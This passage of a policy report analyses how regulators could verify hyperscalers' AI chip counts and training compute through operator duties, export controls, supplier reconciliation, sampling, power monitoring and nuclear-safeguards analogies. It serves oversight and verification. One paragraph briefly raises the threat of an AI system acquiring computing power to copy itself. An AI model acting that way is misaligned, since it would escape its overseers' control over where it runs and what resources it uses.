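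A year later, Heim, Egan and colleagues extended the scheme to internal use and described the duties in more detail. They distinguish keeping records from reporting them. An operator could keep most records itself and hand them over when the law required it, while an unusually large training run might trigger an automatic report. They compare this to selective tax audits, in which the authority can inspect anyone's records but examines only some of them.

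President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, made part of the idea government policy. It called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained highly capable models. Ansari describes two further reporting duties, one for developers who used more than a set amount of computation to train a model, and one for companies hosting a cluster that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 21,700 Ironwood chips, or less than two and a half full pods, would reach 10²⁰ operations per second at their 8-bit rate.

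Google therefore came under the order both as a cloud company with foreign tenants and as the developer of Gemini. The identity checks did not cover American tenants, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to those who used computing on the scale of frontier models.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari says it showed that reporting by cloud companies is workable, but notes that nobody tested whether the reports would be reliable if a company tried to cheat. The claim that reporting is workable is slightly too strong for the identity checks, which were still only a proposed rule when the order ended.

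### Matching each function to a duty

The table splits metering into two rows because the same record is much better evidence about a tenant than about the operator.

| Function | What a chip feature does | Operator duty that could replace it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Timed replies limit how far the chip can be from known servers | Declare every site and the chips there, and report moves | Chips or sites that the operator leaves out |
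| Protection against theft | A lock or expiring license can disable a chip after a thief takes it | Security standards, inventories and controlled disposal | Highly skilled attackers, and chips already stolen |
| Identification of users | Attestation identifies a device and its software, but not the customer | Customer checks | Front companies, and customers who use several operators |
| Limits on use | The chip slows or stops without a valid license | Refuse, slow or suspend service | Somebody has to act, and the operator has to stop its own jobs |
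| Metering of tenants | The chip signs a count of its work | Chip-hour records | Errors in converting hours to operations, and split jobs |
| Metering of the operator's own training | The chip signs a count, using keys the operator controls | Internal chip-hour records | The verifier has to believe the operator |

### Location and theft

A site declaration can locate a chip more precisely than a ping can, down to the building and even the row of racks. It can also include chips that can't answer a ping because they are switched off, broken or still in their boxes.

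A duty on the operator to declare where its chips are could stand in well for a location feature, provided somebody checks the list. An operator can leave chips out of its declaration, but a location feature has almost the same weakness, because a verifier can ping only the chips it knows about. If Google registered 50,000 TPUs and kept another 1,000 off the register, the missing 1,000 would not show up in either system. A regulator would need an independent count to find them either way.

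Operator duties are a weaker substitute for chip features when the concern is theft. Guards, cameras and access controls help prevent a theft, but once a chip is stolen the operator can do nothing more to the hardware itself. A chip that needs a regularly renewed license to keep running would still become useless after it was stolen.

Operators already do much of what a security standard would require. Heim and colleagues write that operators are typically responsible for protecting the premises, installing firmware security updates and disposing of old hardware safely. They think these measures, combined with good security by the customer, are probably enough against opportunistic attackers but not against persistent experts with plenty of resources. The law could demand more, as it already does of data centers that hold American health records or defense data.

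The stronger attackers are a realistic worry. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, lists controlled advanced chips among the things that make US data centers attractive to foreign adversaries. It adds that US agencies have warned of state-sponsored intruders gaining footholds in critical infrastructure networks for later attacks.

A lock on the chip would add only a little protection for an in-house TPU, since a thief would struggle to use it outside Google's systems. A foreign state might find it more useful to copy a finished model's weights, and a lock on the TPU would not stop it from running them on other hardware. Good network security would help protect both the weights and the chips, so a regulator with limited time should probably start there.

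### Identity and limits on use

An operator can be required to identify its customers, which no chip feature can do. Attestation can't show who is paying or who controls the company that signed the contract. The customer checks that Ansari describes cover owners, key personnel and stated purpose, and they rely on documents and interviews.

Customer checks can still fail. A front company may have convincing papers, and a customer turned away by one operator can go to another. Ansari rates the checks as near-term rather than currently deployable because operators would have to coordinate. Common record formats and a government office able to combine the records would help.

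Egan and Heim also consider an AI system that tries to acquire computing power for itself, perhaps to copy itself. To guard against this, they want operators to confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. That check would be of little use if the system were already running inside the operator's own fleet, where the work might not go through customer registration.

Duties on the operator could also stand in well for chip features that limit use. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible" because cloud companies already do it. Less drastically, the operator could reduce a customer's share of chips or slow a suspicious job while investigating it. It could also refuse to start a large training run until the customer proved it had notified the government.

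Stopping one particular model is harder, because an operator generally can't tell which model a tenant is running without looking at the tenant's code or data. Heim and colleagues therefore consider enforcement against individual models impossible today without that access. The operator would instead have to suspend the whole account, which could interrupt a hospital's chatbot along with the forbidden job.

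A license on the chip stops the chip when it expires, even if everybody has forgotten about it, whereas suspension depends on the operator noticing a problem and acting. A law can partly copy this by requiring approval before a run starts, so that an operator that fails to get it is in violation, but the machines would keep running until somebody turned them off.

If the forbidden job is Google's own, suspension means that a regulator orders Google to stop and Google obeys. This is less reassuring than having Google cut off a tenant, but refusing a direct order is an open breach that a court can punish. The harder problem is learning about the job in time to give the order, which again depends on metering.

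### Metering

Operators bill tenants by the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour. Egan and Heim chose total operations as their measure partly because an operator can work it out from these records:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

For example, 1.2 million hours on Ironwood chips, using 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak rate, come to about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The same hours would yield about 6 × 10²⁴ operations at 30 percent of peak, and at most 2 × 10²⁵ even at full speed. Chip-hours therefore put a firm upper limit on the number of operations, and the operator can narrow the estimate with data on how busy the chips were.

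Ansari describes how this could work as an alarm. The operator keeps a running count of a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 1.2 million chip-hours, the first warning might come at 600,000, leaving time to ask questions.

These records are good evidence about tenants because a provider like Google does not want to undercharge a tenant like Anthropic, and the tenant does not want to pay for hours it didn't use.

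Google's own training has no such check, though Google must have some internal record of which teams get its scarce TPUs. A law could require it to keep those records for several years and hand them over on request. The records would be useful because engineers and managers plan their work with them. To deceive the regulator, Google would probably have to keep a false set alongside the real one, and more people would know about it.

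But the regulator would still be relying on figures that Google reports about itself. A dishonest manager could omit several pods, report one large run as a dozen experiments, or record training as inference. The company could use the same false label throughout its records, and no customer would have a reason to object.

A meter on the TPU would not solve this by itself, because its signed count would also come from Google. Solving it requires independent evidence, such as an inspector's findings or readings from a power meter that Google doesn't control. Duties cannot fully replace features when all the evidence comes from the operator, but that is also when features on an in-house chip are least convincing.

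### The trusted data center authorization

The fullest set of operator duties drafted so far comes from US export controls. Shipping advanced chips to certain countries requires a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let a data center operator apply instead to become a "validated end user", a recipient the government had vetted in advance. Suppliers could then ship chips to the operator's approved sites more quickly. The program excluded countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

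The approval set rules for how the operator used the chips, what it certified, which records it kept and how the government reviewed it. An operator could move chips within a country only to another of its own approved locations, and it needed separate permission to reexport them to anybody else. These legal limits did roughly what a location lock built into the chip would do. They also suited in-house chips well, since the company that received a TPU would also keep it.

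In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) expanded the program. The rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for lower-risk cases. The government would weigh how sensitive the destination was, how much computing power the chips would provide and which security measures the recipient accepted. The rule also put new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

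Many countries would have had a limit on the total computing power they could import. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments could double their limit to as many as 100,000 advanced chips by signing an agreement with the United States, so the ordinary limit was about 50,000. A limit equal to the total processing performance of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 21,400 Ironwoods, or a little over two full pods.

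Trusted operators' chips would not count against these national limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company based in the United States or one of a small group of close allies could apply for "universal" status, which covered sites in many countries. Companies from anywhere else except Macau and the embargoed countries could apply for "national" status, which gave them their own allocation in a given country.

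In return, the operator would accept conditions on its ownership, staff, supply chain and cybersecurity. It would have to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services that handle unclassified data. These duties apply to the company regardless of who designed the chip.

Under the ownership rules, the company that owned the chips would apply for government approval, even if one firm owned the building, another guarded it and a third managed the software. An applicant that could not certify everything itself had to name the other firms and might have to obtain written assurances from them. For Google's TPUs in a building run by Fluidstack, that would have meant establishing which firm controlled what before the government gave its approval.

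The rule also limited how widely a company with universal status could spread its computing power. An American company would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the listed allies combined. No other country could have more than 7 percent. An American company with a fleet equal to a million Ironwoods would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in a country such as Brazil.

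The Diffusion Rule's percentage limit would have had the useful side effect of bringing domestic in-house chips into an export-control report. To show that less than 7 percent of its computing was in Brazil, Google would have had to report its total, including TPUs in Iowa that never left the United States, although it would still have calculated that total itself. The certification clause in the Chip Security Act covers only chips that go abroad.

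Under the arrangement, the operator accepted close oversight and in return could build abroad without asking permission for each shipment. A chip that stays in the United States doesn't need an export license, so its operator would get no equivalent reward. Congress would have to impose the duties directly or offer something else that operators wanted.

Nobody knows how well the bargain would have worked. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the rule on November 19, 2026, and confirms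 that the government never enforced it.

Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule's effects. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter that welcomed the repeal, describes the rule as central planning that pushed allies toward other suppliers. That is a serious objection to national quotas, but a much weaker one to the security and ownership conditions, which a government could keep without rationing chips.

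A license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule that applies US controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology are the two parts of the Diffusion Rule that survive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The second matters for TPUs because it keeps a chip made in Taiwan under American export rules whichever country it goes to.

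The status of the trusted data center program is less clear. Gayed reports that the November rule deleted the program's framework from the regulations. But the original version came from the separate 2024 rule, so repealing the Diffusion Rule would not necessarily have removed it. An operator planning a site abroad should check the amended regulations to see whether the program still exists.

### Which duties are in force now?

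In the United States, operators' current duties mostly concern chips abroad. The November 2026 rule limits remote access by Chinese companies, and as part of complying, data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. The rule also sets reporting conditions for sending chips without a license to American companies in five countries. No general federal duty appears to have replaced the identity checks planned under Executive Order 14110, and the November rule would not require Google to report a training run on its own TPUs in Iowa.

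The EU regulates Google's training because Google is a model developer. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the 10²⁵ threshold has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether the developer rents, buys or designs its chips. The UK relies on developers to voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test models before release. As Ansari points out, the UK, the EU and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check developers' computing figures.

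The EU has a reporting duty for operators, though it comes from energy policy. Heim and colleagues report that owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must disclose their energy use, installed power and data traffic, among other figures. A full Ironwood pod would pass that threshold even if each chip drew only 55 watts, far less than a modern accelerator needs. Google's site in Finland would therefore have to report even if it never had a tenant.

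Those figures could give a regulator a rough upper limit on how many accelerators a site can run, but they would not reveal an unreported training run. At half its peak speed, one Ironwood pod could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five and a half days, or 1.5 percent of a year. At a site running ten pods all year, that job would use roughly 0.15 percent of the annual energy, too little to notice in a total that covers all the chips' work.

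## Can outsiders audit a fleet without help from the chips?

An annual energy total is too coarse to reveal one training run, but auditors could also use other evidence. With access to suppliers' records and to the buildings, outsiders could check fairly well how many chips a hyperscaler has and where they are, even if the chips had no governance features. Checking what the chips have been doing is much harder. Researchers have tested methods for that on small numbers of Nvidia chips and in simulations, so it is unclear how well they would work on a fleet of TPUs.

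Baker and colleagues limit their verification plan to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. An audit with the same aim can tolerate small errors.

### Declaring the sites and chips

The operator first declares every site where it keeps AI chips. For each chip, it lists a serial number, model, building, rack and status, such as in service, awaiting repair or destroyed. All entries should describe the same moment, say midnight on June 30, so that a chip in transit appears exactly once. The operator should also declare which chips it has wired together, because large training runs need connected chips.

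The declaration should also include floor plans. Nuclear inspectors check a plant's design, sometimes during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar check for data centers. Hyperscalers are still building many of their data centers, so inspectors could see the newest ones before the equipment arrives.

### Comparing the list with suppliers' records

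The auditor then works out how many chips the operator ought to have, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium:

chips the operator should hold = chips delivered − chips sold − chips destroyed

The number of chips delivered should come from the companies that made them. For a TPU, these are the foundry that processed the silicon wafers, the memory makers, the packaging plant and the design partner that shipped the finished product.

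Suppose Google declares 100,000 chips, each with two compute dies and eight stacks of memory. The packaging plant should have used about 200,000 good dies and 800,000 memory stacks. If a wafer yields 50 good dies, the foundry should have processed about 4,000 wafers. Now suppose the memory makers' records show 840,000 stacks. The auditor would have 40,000 to explain, enough for another 5,000 chips. The explanation may be innocent, since some stacks fail during assembly and others sit in a warehouse, but Google would have to produce the scrap records or show the auditor the warehouse. (The yield and the memory figures are round numbers for illustration.)

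Wafer records are the least precise of the four because yields vary. With 52 good dies per wafer instead of 50, the same 4,000 wafers would make 4,000 more chips. Packaging and shipping records are more precise because they count finished units.

The industry is small enough to make an outside audit practical. O'Gara and colleagues report that, as of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centers were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced. In-house chips are also easier to reconcile than merchant chips, because each order has a single customer. Google now sells some of its TPUs, but it can tell the auditor who bought them.

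The auditor needs the actual records, because Epoch AI's public estimates of TPU numbers are much too uncertain to reveal a gap of a few thousand chips. Many of the suppliers are in Asia, where an American regulator can't just demand their files, although it could require Google to obtain them. The suppliers also want to keep Google's business. Baker and colleagues treat supplier documents and financial audits only as supplements to stronger methods, and note that financial papers could be forged. Forging a consistent set across four companies would be harder than altering Google's own inventory, but a government determined to cheat might manage it.

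Some early records may be incomplete, so the first audit would probably have to accept a physical count of older chips as its starting point and apply the full reconciliation to new ones.

### Inspecting a random sample

Next, the auditor draws serial numbers at random from the declared list and goes to see those chips. If the operator has declared N chips, m of them are missing and the auditor checks n, the chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

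1 − (1 − n/N)^m

Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes none of the m missing chips is roughly (1 − n/N)ᵐ. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip among 100,000 declared chips. The last column gives the time the missing chips would need to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, assuming they are Ironwoods running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

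| Missing chips | Random checks needed | Time for the missing chips to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 298 | about 50 days |
| 100 | about 2,950 | about 16 months |
| 10 | about 25,900 | nearly 14 years |

At ten minutes per chip, 298 checks would take about 50 hours and 2,950 would take nearly 500. Looking for ten missing chips would take more than 4,300 hours, or about two years' work for one person. Ten chips are of little use for frontier training, so a regulator concerned with large training runs could reasonably aim to detect a gap of 100 to 1,000 chips.

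A larger fleet doesn't necessarily need a larger sample. In a fleet of a million chips, about 325 checks would give a 95 percent chance of noticing a gap the size of one full Ironwood pod. About 2,990 checks would give the same chance of noticing a gap of 1,000 chips.

The auditor has to sample chips individually, even though that means opening more machines. Ironwood boards hold four chips each, and chips are likely to go missing a whole board at a time, so checking all four chips on 75 boards would be closer to 75 independent checks than 300. If 1 percent of the boards were gone, checking 75 would give only a 53 percent chance of finding a gap.

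A missing chip doesn't prove a violation, because a technician may have sent it for repair that morning or mistyped its number. The operator should get a short time to produce it. After 298 successful checks, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 chips are missing, but can't say that none are. If the same 1,000 chips stayed missing, a second audit of the same size with a fresh sample would raise the chance of detection to 99.75 percent.

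Sampling a declared list cannot reveal an undeclared site, but the suppliers' records might, because a supplier had to make the site's chips. Ansari adds that infrared images can detect the heat from an undeclared data center. Baker and colleagues warn that such searches could miss sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and that they become less useful as developers learn to spread training over many small clusters.

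### Checking power and cooling

The auditor can also check whether a site's electricity use fits the declared number of chips. Suppose each chip, with its share of the host computer and network, draws 1 kilowatt at full load. A site with 100,000 chips should draw at most 100 megawatts for computing. If the meter on the computing halls read 130 megawatts, the site would almost certainly contain equipment missing from the list. The utility's meter is particularly useful because Google doesn't control it.

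Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove, so cooling provides a second measurement:

heat removed = water flow × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

Removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2.4 metric tons of cooling water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. Measuring the water's flow and temperature rise also works at sites that generate some of their own power, where the utility's meter would understate the power used.

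Neither measurement is precise enough to find a small discrepancy. A thousand chips would draw only 1 megawatt out of 100, and the load changes by much more than that with the type of work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training came within about 3 percent of the hardware's maximum power, while inference left about 21 percent unused. By those figures, the same 100,000 chips would peak at about 97 megawatts in training and 79 megawatts in inference. The difference equals the full load of 18,000 chips, so an auditor who doesn't know what the chips are doing can catch only very large errors by measuring power.

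### Accounting for the chips' time

The auditor can start with the operator's log of the jobs its chips ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a form of accounting in which a data center registers its chips' activities, lets a verifier check the register, and then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

An auditor may have to account for nearly all of a fleet's work to rule out a large training run. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. Ironwoods running at half speed would need 1.2 million chip-hours for 10²⁵ operations, only 1.7 percent of that total. An auditor who had verified 98 percent of the month's work could still miss a training run of that size. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to enforce, because a violation would take up about a sixth of the month's chip-hours.

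The operator already has much of the raw data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and learned that operators often record how busy the chips are and how machines communicate, to run their services more efficiently. But when Google trains its own models, an auditor would still have only Google's figures.

Interviews with staff are another check. Baker and colleagues count 1,254 listed contributors to Google's Gemini models, 712 of them core contributors. Many people would therefore have to keep quiet about a large undeclared run, unless Google restricted it to a small team. Baker and colleagues expect this safeguard to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

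### Recognizing training from its physical traces

Training and inference use a chip differently, so hardware measurements may show which one it is running. Governance papers often cite 95 percent accuracy for this method, but that figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

The data came from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 jobs that researchers ran on Nvidia V100 chips and labeled by hand. Seven sensors recorded each chip's activity, memory use, temperature and power, but the data included no network measurements. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) trained standard classification software on summaries of these records and reached slightly more than 95 percent accuracy.

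Ansari presents this as accuracy in identifying AI training. But every labeled job was AI training, and the software had to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network was running. The experiment therefore did not test whether software can tell training from inference, or AI from a weather simulation. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have divided the data by chip, so records from one job could have been in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier.

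Heim and colleagues add that the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware, and that real customers' work would vary more. They also say a 5 percent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. At that rate, 10,000 jobs a month would produce about 500 wrong labels.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether software could recognize training from nine of a chip's built-in counters, read once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, the software separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised work. It generally also did well on data-center chips that weren't used to develop it. The largest machines had eight chips, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on a pod of thousands.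 The method also works only if the operator cannot alter the counters. Google operates its TPUs and writes their firmware, so an outsider would need a hardware guarantee that the readings are genuine, the kind of built-in feature this audit is supposed to do without.

An auditor can avoid that problem by measuring the current a chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered. It could distinguish training mainly by the step in which the chip updates the model's weights.

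That is a good result for one chip, but Gargiulo and Kulp haven't shown that it holds for other hardware, or for a rack in which many chips share a power supply. Fitting a probe to each chip in a fleet of 100,000 would be a large installation job, and the auditor would probably need people on site to guard the probes.

A meter for the entire building would be far cheaper. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle of computing and exchanging results about once a second, and power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. At that rate,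 a site doing only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, but combining the readings over a day cuts the chance of a false alarm to roughly 0.1 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues obtained all of these results from simulated data, because companies keep measurements of real facilities secret. They built the simulated inference load themselves and haven't checked it against a real one. The method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so some ordinary inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, could produce a similar pattern.

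For a hyperscaler, the more basic limitation is that training is usually legal. A training rhythm is a reason to investigate a site that is supposed to do only inference, as one full of Maia 200 or TPU 8i chips might be. But an auditor learns nothing new from detecting that rhythm at a site where Google openly trains Gemini. There, the auditor would need to know how large each run was, and Kimpson and colleagues say a power meter provides only weak evidence of that.

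### Repeating some of the work

Outsiders can check more directly by repeating a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. This is hard because the same work can give different results, since computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. In one test, a language model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to pick the most likely word each time.

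*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to handle this for inference. Language models choose each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the operator and verifier use the same seed, their copies of the model should choose nearly all the same tokens. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The verifier scores the remaining differences to see whether rounding could explain them. When the researchers replaced a model with a cheaper version that stored its weights in 4 bits, the method detected the switch almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

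The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model, and Gemini's weights are among Google's most valuable secrets. The method also covers only inference that the company declares, so it can confirm that an answer came from a particular model but can't show that the chips did no other work.

Baker and colleagues propose checking training by rerunning random segments to see whether they approximately reproduce the claimed results. They consider this unfinished research, partly because verifiers still need reliable tests for fabricated training records. Verifiers also need a data center that both sides trust with the code and data, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order."

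In-house chips are harder to audit because the verifier may be unable to buy any, as is still the case with Maia and MTIA. The verifier could ask the operator to convert its code for other hardware and accept small differences in the results. Emulating one accelerator in software on another is impractical, because it would multiply the computing needed by around 10,000, according to an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues. Google's decision to sell TPUs therefore makes its own fleet somewhat easier to audit, though a verifier might worry that a TPU bought from Google has hidden functions.

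### Watching the network

Rerunning a sample is useful only if the operator can't change its account of the work afterwards. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose to prevent this by monitoring every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. As in Harack and colleagues' scheme, a device on each cable would send the verifier only hashes of the passing data, and the operator would later supply the data behind some of them for checking at a secure facility.

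The arithmetic is similar to that for counting chips. If the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰), however much data the site handles. The device also splits the light in the optical cables so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, and neither has to trust a processor the other supplied.

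Cankaya and colleagues believe that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the design could work at sites with more than 100,000 accelerators. So far, they have a design and a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center is about 2,500 times faster, but other engineers have built similar equipment that handles such speeds.

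Even a working device would record only what enters and leaves the building, and a training run takes place almost entirely inside. The aim is to stop the operator from getting the results of undeclared work out, which depends on inspectors making sure that the building has no other connection. The scheme would not cover undeclared sites. The operator would also have to store the data behind every hash, including customers' conversations with a chatbot, for as long as the rules required.

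### What existing cloud audits cover

One possibility is to use the security audits that cloud companies already undergo regularly. The most common is SOC 2, a report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines whether a company's controls meet criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. The more demanding version, Type 2, tests whether the controls worked over several months or more.

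FedRAMP is more prescriptive. The US government sets a list of required controls, which is longer for more sensitive data, and an outside assessor tests the cloud service against it. These include controls on staff access, encryption, physical security and incident response. The cloud company must also keep an inventory of the equipment that makes up the service.

SOC 2 and FedRAMP audits could save a chip auditor some work. If an assessor has already checked who can enter a building, how the company disposes of old hardware and who can edit its logs, the auditor has a better idea of how far to trust the company's records. But neither audit requires anyone to compare the number of accelerators with a foundry's shipments or to add up the computation in a training run. Neither limits that computation either, so a company could pass both while training a model above a legal limit.

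Their scope is also a problem, because each covers a particular service, generally one that the company offers to customers. A cluster that Google uses only to develop Gemini could fall outside both. Heim and colleagues sensibly mention FedRAMP as an example of what tougher security standards for frontier AI might look like, but a chip audit would need additional rules of its own.

### Secrets, independence and cost

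A list of every chip's location would be valuable to competitors, spies and thieves. Google could limit the risk by giving the auditor the total for each site and a hash of the detailed list. The auditor would pick entries at random, and Google would reveal only those. The hash would prevent Google from changing the list after learning which entries the auditor had picked. Suppliers could report quantities without prices.

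Checking the chips' work involves more sensitive secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier guard the computers in the data center that reruns jobs, while the operator controls what information leaves. The operator's staff could accompany inspectors on data center visits, as host countries' staff have done in nuclear inspections for decades.

The cloud company normally hires and pays the assessor for both SOC 2 and FedRAMP, which gives the assessor a reason to keep it happy. Large accounting firms may also sell consulting services to the same company. Paid auditors can still be frank, as NCC Group was about Google's power over its own private computing service. To check compliance with a legal limit on Google's training, though, it would be safer for the regulator to choose the auditor, decide what to examine and recover the cost through a fee on operators. A foreign government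 verifying compliance with a treaty would want its own inspectors or those of an international body.

Counting chips would be cheap. At $200 an hour, 500 hours of inspection would cost $100,000. Rerunning work would cost much more, because a verifier would need roughly 1,000 similar chips of its own to repeat 1 percent of what 100,000 chips did. For inference, it might need only 200 to 330, since a computer can check a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

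## What does arms control teach about counting by site and tagging each item?

Arms control inspectors have two main ways of counting. In material accountancy, they compare a site's declared stocks and deliveries with what they find there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, accounts for uranium and plutonium this way, site by site. In item-level tagging, each controlled object has its own number, and inspectors can check whether it is at its recorded location. The United States and Russia used tagging for missiles.

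Counting by site, with serial numbers as a check, is the better model for accelerators that stay in a hyperscaler's data centers. Tracking each chip becomes worthwhile when chips change hands. But even an accurate count from either method reveals very little about what the chips are computing.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make them, and accepts IAEA checks known as safeguards. The IAEA's template for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), applies to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including material the country produced itself.

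*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the IAEA's early safeguards only checked the peaceful use of some nuclear exports. American chip controls are still close to that stage, since they mostly apply when a chip or a service crosses a border. They can miss a TPU that stays in Iowa, just as export-based safeguards would have missed uranium that a country mined and enriched at home.

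Nuclear safeguards also start with records that operators must keep. Each state must run a national accounting system, and IAEA inspectors check its findings with their own measurements, so nobody has to rely only on the operator's records.

Inspectors divide a plant into material balance areas. An area can be a whole building or one part of it, as long as the operator can measure everything that crosses the boundary and take stock of what is inside. At most sites, a full stocktake happens about once a year. The gap between the books and the stocktake is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation:

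MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening stock, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the closing stock that the operator actually finds.

Plutonium often comes as a liquid or powder, which nobody can weigh perfectly, and some of it sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary puts the standard error of the balance at 1 percent for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. For a plant handling 800 kilograms a year, that is 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. If inspectors accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a loss would have to reach about 26 kilograms before they had a 95 percent chance of noticing it from the accounts alone. Someone who gradually took less than that could go unnoticed, because the loss could pass for measurement error.

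The IAEA therefore backs up the accounts with cameras and seals. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Baker reports that inspectors checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020.

Some nuclear material comes in units that inspectors can count and identify, such as the sealed fuel assemblies delivered to a reactor. In an area that holds only such items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and the IAEA investigates any other result. An operator could still try to cheat by replacing a real assembly with a dummy, or by borrowing assemblies from another plant until the inspectors had left, and both tricks could also work with chips.

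### What would 400 missing chips mean?

Suppose a data center starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and retires 5,000. At the end of the year, a full count finds 114,600:

(100,000 + 20,000 − 5,000) − 114,600 = 400

The gap is about 0.35 percent of the 115,000 chips that should be there. At the plutonium plant, a gap of that size would be well within normal measurement error. But chips are counted in whole numbers, so the operator can't attribute the gap to imprecise measurement.

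The gap may still have a clerical cause, such as a delivery entered twice. Serial numbers let the operator identify the missing 400 and look up the last entry for each, whereas there is often no way to tell which grams of plutonium are missing.

Checking serial numbers also reveals errors that cancel out in a count. If 600 of the 114,600 chips found were never recorded, then 1,000 recorded chips are missing, although the equation still gives 400. If another 400 unrecorded chips turned up, the balance would be zero with those 1,000 chips still missing. An auditor who matched serial numbers would notice this, as well as any chips borrowed from another building, unless somebody had relabeled them. A site count therefore needs a list of serial numbers, but the regulator doesn't need to know about every move within the building.

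The balance also depends on accurate figures for deliveries and removals. If Google didn't record a delivery and sent the chips to a hidden site, the declared site would still balance. The IAEA guards against this by matching one site's shipments with another's receipts, much as a chip auditor would use suppliers' records. Removals also need to be verified. Under the IAEA's template, safeguards on used-up material end only when the agency determines that it has been consumed or is no longer usable. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule for retired chips.

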